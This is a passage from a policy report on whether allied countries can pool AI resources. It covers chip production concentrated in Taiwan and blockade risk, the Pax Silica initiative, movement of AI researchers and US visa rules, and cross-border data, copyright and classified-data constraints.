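A company that makes less than 40% of its American supply in the United States would have to pay tariffs on the rest or start another factory to regain the larger allowance, so companies would have a reason to always keep a factory under construction.

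Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the same percentage for a much bigger goal, moving 40% of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied in February 2026 that this was impossible. TSMC's building plans support her. Its overseas plants, not all of which are in the United States, make up less than a third of its new plants and a smaller share of all its plants.

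### Is concentration a problem?

There is a good case for leaving the factories where they are. Making chips in one place lets a company spread research costs over more wafers, share engineers between neighbouring plants and learn faster from mistakes. If allies trade freely, they all share these benefits, and an American chip factory that duplicates one in Tainan raises the coalition's costs for little gain.

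If Taiwan were blockaded, the coalition would keep the chips it had already installed, but the supply of new ones would almost stop, because Taiwan supplies both the logic and the packaging. Korean memory would pile up with nothing to attach it to. The losses would grow quickly. According to Epoch AI, the four American designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, so losing the production of 2025 would have meant losing components worth more than twice everything they bought the year before.

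Samsung and Intel can also make advanced logic chips, and Intel has its own packaging technology. But engineers would have to redesign a chip made for TSMC's process before either company could make it, which usually takes more than a year, and neither has nearly as much spare capacity for AI chips as TSMC. China would suffer too, since it buys chips from Taiwan, though it has been building its own factories.

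The numbers above allow a rough estimate of whether backup factories are worth their cost. Making a chip's logic outside Taiwan adds at most 6.7% to the cost of its components. If a blockade stopped all Taiwanese production for a year, every chip made elsewhere would be one the coalition would otherwise have lost. If those chips are valued only at the cost of their components, the backup pays for itself when the chance of such a blockade is more than about 7% a year. But buyers value chips at far more than that. Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% suggests a price around four times its costs, which lowers the break-even chance to less than 2% a year.

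This calculation assumes that the backup factories can get memory and packaging. Without them, the extra money buys no protection. Losing access to packaging caused a shortage on a small scale in 2025. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from the company's plant in Dongguan, which packaged most of its European-made chips. Nexperia's wafer factory in Hamburg was untouched, but within weeks carmakers were running short of simple chips. In a blockade of Taiwan before 2028, much of Arizona's output would likewise be stuck without packaging. Packaging plants therefore deserve subsidies before another logic factory does.

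A tariff dispute between allies is much less dangerous, because a tariff makes chips more expensive but doesn't stop them from arriving. In Carnegie's model of an American data centre, a moderate tariff on servers cost the owner less than a third as much as a year's delay. Tariffs are more awkward when production is split between countries. A die that TSMC makes in Arizona and packages in Taiwan comes back as an import, so a broad tariff could tax American-made silicon unless the rules exempted it. The greater risk is that the other side retaliates with its own controls, for example by delaying licences for machines or know-how. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened licensing for exports there of photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide, which Korean companies needed to make chips and displays. It did not lift the restrictions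 until 2023. Such controls also hurt the country that imposes them, and Japanese suppliers lost Korean orders.

### Pax Silica

The main attempt to coordinate all this is Pax Silica, an initiative the United States launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. The first seven signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate, vaguer AI Opportunity Statement.

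The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long. Its signatories promise to work together on everything from minerals to frontier models, to reduce "excessive dependencies", and to "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners. It sets no quantities, deadlines or penalties, and it doesn't change Taiwan's N-2 limit, South Korea's approval rules or any country's equipment licensing.

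Taiwan and the Netherlands, which hold the narrowest bottlenecks in chip production, were not full members of the Pax Silica initiative at first. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Taiwan only as a guest. It lists the Netherlands as a member, but Science Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reported about a month after the launch that the country had not signed. One observer quoted there called the initiative largely symbolic and expected any investments to take five to ten years to produce results. That estimate seems only slightly pessimistic, given TSMC's four and a half years per factory.

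Before the EU joined Pax Silica, France blocked the European Commission from getting a mandate to negotiate in March 2026. France feared that the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests and leave the United States in charge, according to Paulic in *Semiconductors*. French officials even called it an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. France told Agence Europe that seven other member states also wanted clarification and objected to the American refusal to negotiate.

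The objections had some basis, since Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed individually, and some governments worried that the United States would divide the EU. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, the Commission won over the doubters by assuring them that it would consult the member states, that the declaration is not legally binding, and that European export controls and investment screening would stay as they are. The Commission also said it would ask the United States to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that it had signed on the EU's behalf in June, shortly after adopting plans for a second Chips Act to strengthen Europe's own supply. The assurances made it easy to join, but they also mean that joining did not make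 any European input more available to the other members.

In August the question was whether members could also belong to a rival group. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Reuters had seen a draft State Department letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but Xi Jinping had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, and Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both.

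The draft had no date, and the State Department declined to comment on it. If the United States enforced such a rule, the coalition would become more coherent and possibly smaller. Close allies such as Japan would lose nothing, as they have no plans to join China's organisation. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals that the other members want, would have to choose between the two. The penalty is also mild, since members would lose only the access to shared investment opportunities that the Taipei Times describes. A country that can sell its minerals to both sides may not think that access is worth an exclusive commitment.

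Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets up five working groups and defines the technologies and infrastructure that need protection. It creates no treaty obligations or trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The signatories are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Radar Digital, 2026; Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). South Korea makes most of the world's HBM. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed, so the group lacks the main maker of logic dies and the only maker of the machines that print them.

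The initiative has little money so far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and raises the question of how the members will finance it. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, or about $250 million every day and a half. Agreeing in advance who gets scarce chips, memory and packaging in an emergency would be cheaper and more useful. The original declaration does not cover this, and the EU can already require some of its subsidised factories to serve Europeans first.

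## Can researchers and engineers move between allies?

Moving chip production to Arizona also meant moving technicians from Taiwan. A researcher can travel from London to San Francisco in a day, but has to want to go and needs permission to enter the country, to work there and sometimes to see the work.

### Where the leading researchers are

More of the world's top AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the shares from a study by Carnegie China, and the last two rows below follow by subtraction:

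| Place of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| All other countries | 26.5% | 25.2% |
| All countries except China | 72.9% | 59.4% |

Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* describes the United States and China as extending their lead. Their combined share rose only slightly, from 73.5% to 74.8%, and China accounts for all of the gain. The bottom row shows the limit for any coalition without China. Even an alliance of every other country would have seen its share of talent fall by more than 13 points in three years, however many people moved between its members. Among the other countries, the rest of Asia is rising and Europe is slipping. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peking and Tsinghua universities lead the ranking of institutions, while ETH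 Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the top group.

A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer people, because the whole field has grown. Rankings of this kind may also undercount American companies. Damien Ma, who wrote the Carnegie study with Binyi Yang, used to run MacroPolo, a think tank whose earlier talent tracker relied on papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A count of papers would miss many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish little of their most important work.

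The MacroPolo tracker also found that 47% of the top group in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and only 18% in the United States, so American AI research has long depended on immigrants. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). But China needs people who have worked or trained abroad less than it used to. Hsiao's *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (2026) describes a study from Stanford and the Hoover Institution, which found that China now produces frontier researchers who have never studied, worked or published abroad, and also regains some who spent years at American institutions.

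Some scientists are leaving the United States for allied countries. Foreign universities are recruiting them with promises of stable funding and academic freedom, according to Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026). *The U.S. is losing its scientists. These countries are cashing in* (Scoles, 2026) describes the same trend. Both articles are about science in general, though, and cuts to federal grants matter much less to AI researchers employed by companies such as Google.

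### How many of the 87 could a joint project hire?

The most optimistic claim about allied talent comes from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by Oxford's AI governance initiative. The memo proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier AI together, without the United States or China. Of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than those two. The memo concludes that a joint project could "call home" many of them, perhaps a majority.

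The list is the 100 most-cited people on Google Scholar who had tagged themselves "machine learning" on 25 October 2025. The 87 include anyone on it who works outside the United States and China or comes from outside them. Someone who left France as a student and has worked in California for thirty years therefore counts the same as someone who never left Paris. The definition also includes people from Russia and Iran, who would struggle to get a security clearance in any allied country.

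Citations also don't measure who can build a frontier model today. They accumulate over decades, so the list favours people who did their best-known work long ago. Geoffrey Hinton, who was born in Britain and lives in Toronto, qualifies on both grounds, but he is 78 and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Many of the engineers who know how to keep 100,000 chips working on one training run have few papers and may not have a Google Scholar profile.

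The memo gives no split between the two groups, so suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the 87 already work in mid-sized economies and 47 in the United States or China. In 2019 CSET found that more than 80% of foreign students who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed there. If one in five of the 47 were willing to leave, and the project persuaded half of those, it would get about five people from that group. It could also recruit some of the 40, but their current employers, in Toronto or Zurich for example, would lose them.

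Five leading researchers could still be very valuable, especially if younger colleagues followed them. Abecassis and colleagues point to Meta, which had plenty of chips and data but seemed to struggle because it had too few top researchers. Pay need not be an obstacle. Most researchers cost far less than the $100 million or more that Meta reportedly offered a few people in 2025. Paying fifty people $5 million each would cost $250 million a year, a little over 1% of the €20 billion that the memo counts in EU commitments to AI computing. Justifying such salaries might be harder for a government than finding the money.

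The call to come "home" also could not bring every researcher back to their own country. The memo argues that the project needs a few core facilities, fewer than one per member country, to bring enough talent together. If those were in Munich, Paris and Montreal, a Korean or Dutch researcher who answered the call would be moving to another foreign country.

There is some evidence that researchers can be drawn back. Yann LeCun, who was born in France and spent most of his career in America, left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company headquartered in Paris. But he had private investors and a research idea that Meta did not want to prioritise, which is different from being offered a job in an intergovernmental project. The figure of 87 shows that other countries also produce great researchers, but it is poor evidence of how many would move.

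### Visas for the United States

Most skilled workers whom American companies recruit from abroad need an H-1B visa. The law limits new H-1B visas to 85,000 a year, including 20,000 reserved for people with advanced degrees from American universities (Bloomberg Law, *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says*, 2026). Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap. Companies enter their candidates in a lottery every March, and the winners can start work in October. A company that finds the right person in April may therefore have to wait 18 months for them to start.

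In 2026 the government weighted the lottery by pay for the first time. A candidate at the lowest of four wage levels gets one entry and a candidate at the highest gets four, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Companies registered 211,600 candidates, 38.5% fewer than the year before, and 71.5% of those selected had American advanced degrees, up from 57%, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers. Large IT outsourcing firms reportedly cut their registrations by 92%, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026). In the previous lottery the government selected 120,141 registrations, or about 35%, according to National Law Review. If it selected as many in 2026, the average chance rose to 57%, and a well-paid AI researcher had a better chance than that. The lottery has probably become a smaller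 obstacle for AI labs.

It has always mainly affected people from countries that are not allies. Indians receive about 70% of approved H-1B petitions and Chinese citizens about 12%, while no treaty ally gets more than a few per cent. Canadian professionals can use a separate visa without a cap. Australians have 10,500 places of their own each year, which they have never filled, and Singaporeans have 5,400. Japanese, Koreans, Britons and most other Europeans have no such arrangement, but they can apply for two uncapped visas, the O-1 for people of "extraordinary ability" and the L-1 for employees who have worked for at least a year in a company's foreign office. A Japanese researcher with well-known papers can probably get an O-1, but an equally useful engineer with no papers or prizes may have to enter the H-1B lottery.

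In September 2025 President Trump added a charge of $100,000 for new H-1B workers. It applied to people who would get their visas at a consulate abroad, as National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026) explains, so companies could still hire foreign graduates already in the country without paying it. Courts have disagreed about whether it is legal:

- On 23 December 2025 a judge in Washington upheld the charge, and the US Chamber of Commerce appealed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fight Over Trump’s $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee Moves to Appeals Court* (2025). Two of the appeal judges seemed uneasy in March with the government's argument that courts could not review the charge, reported Eakin (2026), in *DC Circ. Skeptical That Review Of $100K H-1B Fee Is Foreclosed*.
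- In June 2026 a judge in Boston struck it down as an illegal tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Is Appealing Ruling on $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).
- On 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend the Boston ruling, as Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, reported. Four days later the immigration agency agreed to stop collecting the money, but said it would start again if the order were lifted, according to AILA's *CA1 Denies Government’s Request for Stay on Order* (2026), a notice from the immigration lawyers' association.

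Trump nevertheless extended the charge in September (BNN Bloomberg, *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year*, 2026). It now runs until 21 September 2027, and a separate order calls for closer scrutiny of employers who hire foreigners (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). The courts were still blocking the charge when Anderson (2026) described the extension in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*.

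A second fee, proposed in August in the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), would be $103,265 for every petition under the cap. It would rest on the department's power to recover its costs, so a ruling against the first charge would not automatically defeat it. It would also cover foreign graduates of American universities, whom the first charge mostly spared.

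A frontier lab could afford either the original $100,000 charge or the proposed fee. For a researcher who earns $1 million a year, $100,000 is about 3% of pay over the three years of a first H-1B. For a university hiring a young researcher from Britain at $70,000, it is more than a year's salary. The proposed fee would exempt universities, so start-ups would be the worst affected.

Processing is slow mainly because of waits for consular interviews and country limits on permanent residence. An employer who pays extra gets a decision on an H-1B petition within 15 business days, but the worker may then have to wait for an interview at a consulate. When the State Department extended its social media checks to H-1B applicants in December 2025, consulates in India postponed many interviews by months. Permanent residence takes longest, because people from any one country normally can't receive more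 than 7% of the employment-based places each year. An Indian engineer can wait more than a decade, while a German engineer usually waits far less.

### Work that depends on nationality

A visa lets a foreign researcher work at an American lab, but it doesn't give them access to classified work. Only American citizens can get a full security clearance. In rare cases, foreigners can get limited access to secret material if they have a skill that no cleared American can offer. A British researcher who wanted to work on classified AI in the United States would first need permanent residence, and would then usually have to live there for five years before applying for citizenship. After that they would need the clearance itself, which has recently taken around eight months at the top-secret level. Allied governments can shorten this process only by agreement, and the case of Australia showed that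 even close allies don't automatically accept each other's vetting.

Unclassified work can still require a deemed export licence, for example if a lab shows controlled chip technology to a foreign engineer. The Commerce Department goes by the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats someone who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian. Under the separate rules for military technology, every citizenship a person has ever held counts, so the same engineer would still be treated as Chinese.

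Citizens of close allies face few difficulties under the commercial rules. Much chip technology needs no licence for them or qualifies for an exception, and published research is not controlled. When the United States restricted advanced AI chips in 2022, it left deemed exports out of the new licence requirements. The rules mostly burden Chinese and Iranian citizens, and there are many of them in AI research. A project that pools allied staff would have to check each person's nationality and might have to keep some people away from parts of the work.

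These terms can change suddenly. In June 2026, a US order cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's newest models.

### The detentions in Georgia

On 4 September 2025, American immigration officers raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building near Savannah, Georgia. They detained 475 people, more than 300 of them South Koreans. Many were engineers and technicians whom suppliers had sent for a few weeks or months to install machines. Some had entered on B-1 business visas and others under the visa waiver for short visits, and the authorities said they were working illegally. After a week in detention, 316 Koreans flew home on a chartered plane. Hyundai's chief executive expected the plant to open at least two to three months late.

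Chip factories need the same kind of visitor as battery factories. The people who know how to install a specialised machine usually work for the company that makes it, and each factory needs them for only a few months. An H-1B visa does not work for this, because the company would have to enter the lottery in March for a visa that starts in October, when the job might already be over. Companies instead sent these workers on short visits under business visas, and everyone involved had an interest in not asking exactly what work those visas allowed.

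The two governments set up a working group, which first met on 30 September. The American side confirmed that Koreans could use B-1 visas and the visa waiver to install, service and repair equipment for Korean investments in the United States. The American embassy in Seoul also opened a desk for investors' visas. These steps clarified the existing rules, which still barred building work, but did not create a new visa. Korean companies had wanted more. Versions of a bill to give Koreans 15,000 skilled-worker visas a year had been before Congress since 2013, but none had passed.

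The raid shows that a factory worth billions can depend on a few hundred short-term visitors. South Korea still confirmed a plan in November 2025 to invest $350 billion in the United States. The raid caused a delay of months, which is short compared with the years it takes to build a chip factory, and governments can avoid such delays with little effort by arranging visas before construction begins.

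### What other allies offer

Other allies have spent the past few years trying to attract the people whom the United States turns away:

| Route | Main terms | Take-up |
|---|---|---|
| EU Blue Card | Job offer above a salary threshold | About 78,000 issued in 2024, over 70% of them by Germany |
| UK Global Talent visa | Prize or expert endorsement, no job offer, no cap | About 3,900 in the year to June 2023 |
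| Canadian permit for H-1B holders | Open work permit, one offer of 10,000 places in 2023 | All places taken within two days |
| Japan's visa for highly skilled professionals | Points for degrees, pay and experience | About 24,000 holders living in Japan at the end of 2023 |

These figures count different things, and all of them include many people who don't work on AI. Still, the British and German figures show that an open visa route may attract few people. Britain doesn't cap Global Talent visas, but applicants must pay the fees upfront. At 2025 rates, a five-year visa cost £5,941 per person, including a £766 fee and five annual health charges of £1,035. A partner paid the same amount. These fees are a serious obstacle for a young researcher with a family, though only a nuisance for a well-paid one.

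The Canadian offer shows how many skilled workers in the United States want an alternative, though most of them probably wanted it as insurance, since applying was easy and nobody had to move. Canada followed it in November 2025 with a plan to spend C$1.7 billion recruiting more than 1,000 leading researchers, or up to C$1.7 million each, including their laboratories. About two thirds of the highly skilled professionals in Japan are Chinese. They add to Japan's talent, but an allied project with nationality rules could not use most of them.

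EU citizens can work in any member state without a visa, but only about 4% of those of working age live in a member state other than their own. Language, family, pensions and housing keep people at home. A coalition that abolished visas between its members should therefore expect modest movement, although AI researchers would move more than average because they mostly work in English.

### Working together without moving

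Allies can also combine their researchers without relocating them. Google has built its Gemini models with teams in London and California since it merged its two main AI laboratories in 2023, which shows that a frontier project can work across an ocean. But those teams belong to one company and share its computer network and secrets. Researchers at two rival companies, or in two governments' laboratories, would have to negotiate access to each other's work.

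On average, distance seems to make breakthroughs less likely. In *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), Lin, Frey and Wu compared 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents by how far apart the team members were. They measured whether later work cited a paper without also citing the older work it built on, a sign that the paper had opened a new direction. Remote teams produced fewer such papers than teams in one place, and their members worked together more on technical tasks and less on conceiving the research. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of distance from the kinds of problem that remote teams choose, and most of the data come from before video calls were routine. Distance may hinder engineering a known type of model less than inventing a new one.

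Visa limits push companies to open offices abroad. The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals that could not get enough H-1B visas hired more people in their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China. A researcher hired in Toronto still works within the coalition, which loses only what is lost by working at a distance, while hiring in Shanghai moves the work outside the coalition.

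However, a foreign company's office doesn't make its researchers available to the host country's own projects. OpenAI opened an office in Zurich in December 2024 by hiring three researchers from Google DeepMind's office there, and about half a year later Meta hired all three. They would count as Swiss talent if researchers were counted by location, but only American companies were competing for them.

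Joint papers also don't reliably follow alliances. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2022*, American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together between 2010 and 2021 than researchers from any other pair of countries, and Britain and China came second. Researchers evidently choose partners by interest and acquaintance, and open science gives allies no special advantage over China.

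### When a move adds something

When a researcher moves from Britain to the United States, the coalition still has the same number of researchers. It gains only if she produces more after the move, and Britain may lose output even then, as the two-country example showed.

Allies may gain when researchers move between them. The United States has about 72% of AI compute and 34% of top researchers, while all other countries except China together have about 18% and 25%. The United States therefore has roughly three times as much compute per top researcher as those countries. The economist Marta Prato studied inventors who moved between Europe and the United States and found that they patented about a third more after moving. Colleagues who stayed behind also patented about 16% more, so some of the benefit returned to the country that lost the inventor. Patents are an imperfect measure, and people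 tend to move when their careers are already advancing quickly, so the true effect of moving may be smaller.

Moving a researcher within one company may add almost nothing. A Google researcher in London can already use Google's chips in Oklahoma, and moving her to California would not give her access to more. The largest gains come from moving people who have too little compute where they are and can't get it remotely, such as a university researcher in Seoul or Warsaw. A visa lottery or a $100,000 charge also matters most for these people.

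Unlike movement between allies, immigration from outside the coalition increases its total supply of talent. An Indian engineer who moves to Toronto adds to that supply, since India is not a member, and a Chinese researcher who stays in California also leaves China, the coalition's main rival, with one fewer. Because Indian and Chinese citizens receive over 80% of H-1B approvals, American visa limits probably hurt the coalition more by keeping outsiders out than by restricting movement between allies.

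## Can data be combined across allied borders?

Unlike a researcher who moves from Seoul to California, a Korean dataset can be in both places at once, because copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. FineWeb, a free collection of web pages for training language models, has about 15 trillion tokens and takes up 44 terabytes. The one-terabit link between Dublin and Osaka imagined earlier would carry it in about six minutes.

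In the two-country example, B's output fell when its researchers left for A. If B shares data instead, both countries can use the data and B produces as much as before. B gives up only exclusive use, though that can matter a great deal to a carmaker whose factory records would help a rival. The main barriers to pooling data are therefore legal and commercial.

Adding up data also creates a problem that adding up chips does not, because allies often hold copies of the same thing:

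usable data = A's data + B's data − the data both already have

Ten allies with a copy of FineWeb each still have 15 trillion tokens between them, not 150 trillion.

The rules differ for personal data, copyrighted text, industrial and health records, and military secrets. Some data fall under more than one set of rules. A hospital scan, for example, is both a health record and personal data.

### Personal data

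The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the export of personal data. The easiest way to export it is under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Companies can then send data there without further approval. Japan, South Korea and Britain have such decisions, and Canada has one for commercial organisations, but Australia has none. Without an adequacy decision, the sender usually needs a contract with standard clauses on data protection, and has to check that the recipient's national law does not override them.

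The United States is on its third arrangement for receiving personal data from the EU. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first, Safe Harbour, in 2015 and the second, Privacy Shield, in 2020, in cases that began with complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. The court objected mainly that American intelligence agencies could collect Europeans' data too broadly and that Europeans had no effective legal remedy.

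The current EU-US Data Privacy Framework dates from July 2023. It rests on an American executive order that limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and on a new Data Protection Review Court that hears Europeans' complaints. American companies join by publicly committing to the framework's rules, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The framework had more than 3,700 participants by November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

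The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought the case, appealed to the Court of Justice, which has not yet ruled. He argues that the review court is not independent and that the safeguards against bulk collection are too weak.

A separate dispute concerns the independence of the FTC, which the framework explicitly mentions. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of a commissioner without cause. Europe's data protection authorities asked the Commission in July to review the framework. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge, but Duball reports that he had not filed it by mid-November. Officials on both sides expect the framework to survive.

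If it doesn't, the damage will depend on the court's reasons. A ruling about the FTC would leave companies free to use standard contracts, which don't depend on that agency. A ruling about surveillance would be more serious, because a contract can't stop an intelligence agency from collecting data either. After the 2020 judgment, Meta kept sending Facebook data to the United States under such contracts, and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion for doing so. But most companies' data kept flowing after both earlier rulings, so another defeat would probably bring legal costs and uncertainty rather than a halt.

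### Copyrighted text

Most text that is useful for training belongs to somebody, and the allies disagree about whether a company needs the owner's permission to train on it:

| Place | Training by a company without permission | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Allowed since 2019 | It must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests or serve to let people enjoy the work itself |
| EU | Allowed unless the owner opts out | Owners of online text must opt out in a machine-readable way |
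| United States | Unsettled | Courts decide case by case whether it is "fair use" |
| Britain | No clear exception | The existing exception covers only non-commercial research |

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training on books was fair use in the cases against Anthropic and Meta. But one judge added that such training would often be illegal, and the other found that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated books. Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. The British government proposed an opt-out like the EU's in December 2024, then backed away after protests from musicians and writers.

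These differences need not keep an ally from using a model, because the copyright law that applies depends mainly on where the copying happens. Japanese law applies to books copied onto a server in Osaka, and Irish and EU law to books copied onto one in Dublin. Getty Images sued the start-up Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also decided that the model was not an infringing copy, since it did not store the photographs, although the judge allowed Getty to appeal. If that ruling stands, a company can train a model in Japan and sell it in Britain.

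The EU has tried to prevent this. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting European opt-outs, and the act's preamble says this applies wherever they train. Even so, a coalition that wanted to use as much text as possible could train in Japan and would risk legal trouble mainly when it offered the model in Europe. Developers can also license text, as OpenAI has done with articles from the German publisher Axel Springer and the French newspaper *Le Monde*. Copyright law therefore has more effect on where companies train and what they pay than on which allies' text they can use.

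### Industrial and health data

Allies have largely agreed not to force each other's companies to store ordinary business data locally. The 2019 digital trade agreement between the United States and Japan bans most such requirements, and so do rules between the EU and Japan that took effect in July 2024. Factory data mostly stay where they are because their owners don't want to share them. A German machine maker may be as unwilling to share fault records with a competitor in Stuttgart as with one in Nagoya, so the national border prevents little additional sharing.

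Health data face stricter limits. In 2018 Finland's public health institute stopped sending data to a long-running American study of diabetes genetics, because the US National Institutes of Health could not give the guarantees that European law required. A group of European academies estimated in 2021 that such problems had affected more than 5,000 joint projects with the institutes in 2019 alone, a count that includes delays as well as cancellations. The present framework doesn't solve this, because only organisations under the authority of the FTC or the US transport department can join, which excludes government agencies and most universities.

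The EU is building a system to let researchers analyze health records without taking copies of them. Under the European Health Data Space, a regulation passed in 2025, national authorities will issue permits to use the records for research, including AI training, from March 2029. Researchers will work inside a secure computing environment and take out only results that don't identify anyone. Allied countries outside the EU can't apply to join the system until 2034.

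### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

Governments can also keep data at home through the cloud services they buy. In June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, partly because European companies' share of their own cloud market had fallen from about 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, describes four "assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy:

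| Level | What the provider must do | Could an American company qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Yes, if no foreign law makes it report security holes that nobody has exploited yet |
| 2 | Also keep operating staff in the EU and block foreign access to data | Possibly, through a specially separated service |
| 3 | Be owned and controlled in the EU | Only if the Commission recognises the United States as a trusted country |
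| 4 | Also have effective control over all its software | No |

Under the European Commission's text, each member state would assess which public activities matter for public order, in fields such as defence, policing, energy and health, and assign them level 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies would have to use at least level 1. They could make exceptions if no suitable service existed or the cost was disproportionate.

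The United States would struggle to qualify for level 3. A trusted country must have an adequacy decision, keep its own cloud market open to EU providers, and be unable to force cloud providers to disrupt their service. The Commission would also consider whether the adequacy decision covers the whole country, and the American one covers only certified organisations. If the Court of Justice struck down the Data Privacy Framework, the United States would fail the test outright. Japan and Britain have broader adequacy decisions and might do better. According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, the condition on disruption became topical nine days after the Commission presented its plans, when a leading American AI model was suddenly suspended.

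The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would make it harder to pool European public data on American clouds, but it is less strict than the debate suggests. Warso and Irion (2026, *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*) put about 70% of public-sector activities at level 1, where American providers can take part, and think the act would probably preserve the status quo. They also note that the assessment leaves out hardware, so a fully European cloud at level 4 could run on Nvidia chips, which remain subject to American re-export rules.

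Warso and Irion also found that the draft restricts foreign companies from training AI on the data a cloud service generates about how it is used, but does not clearly cover all the data customers store there. They want providers to need a public body's explicit consent before training on its data. A ministry could still choose to share its records with an ally, but a cloud company could not use them without permission.

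The act was still legislation in progress on 18 November, according to EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. Several European companies and groups support it, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Members of the European Parliament want it to give Europe more control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that the telecom companies' association welcomes the direction of the Parliament's draft report but urges caution about extending mandatory sovereignty requirements to private operators of critical services.

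Even after adoption, the higher levels would take time to have an effect. Member states would have a year to finish their first assessments, and public bodies would then have up to 12 months to change providers. If the act took effect at the end of 2027, some public bodies would not have to switch until the end of 2029.

### Classified and military data

Intelligence agencies usually share secrets under originator control, which means the agency that supplied a document decides who else may see it. If Britain gives Australia a satellite image on these terms, Australia needs British permission before passing it to Japan. The rule also applies to reports that use the image.

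This is awkward for AI training, which mixes thousands of documents into one set of weights. No public rule settles whether a model counts as a report based on its training data, but a cautious agency would treat it as one, since models can sometimes reproduce that data. Each added source can then shrink the group of allies allowed to use the model. For example, if one document may go only to the United States, Britain and Australia, and another only to the United States, Britain and Canada, a model trained on both could go only to the United States and Britain.

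Asking for permission becomes harder as sources multiply. If a project needs the consent of five agencies and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all five agree is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

With twenty agencies it is 12%. Real agencies influence each other, so the calculation shows only how quickly vetoes add up.

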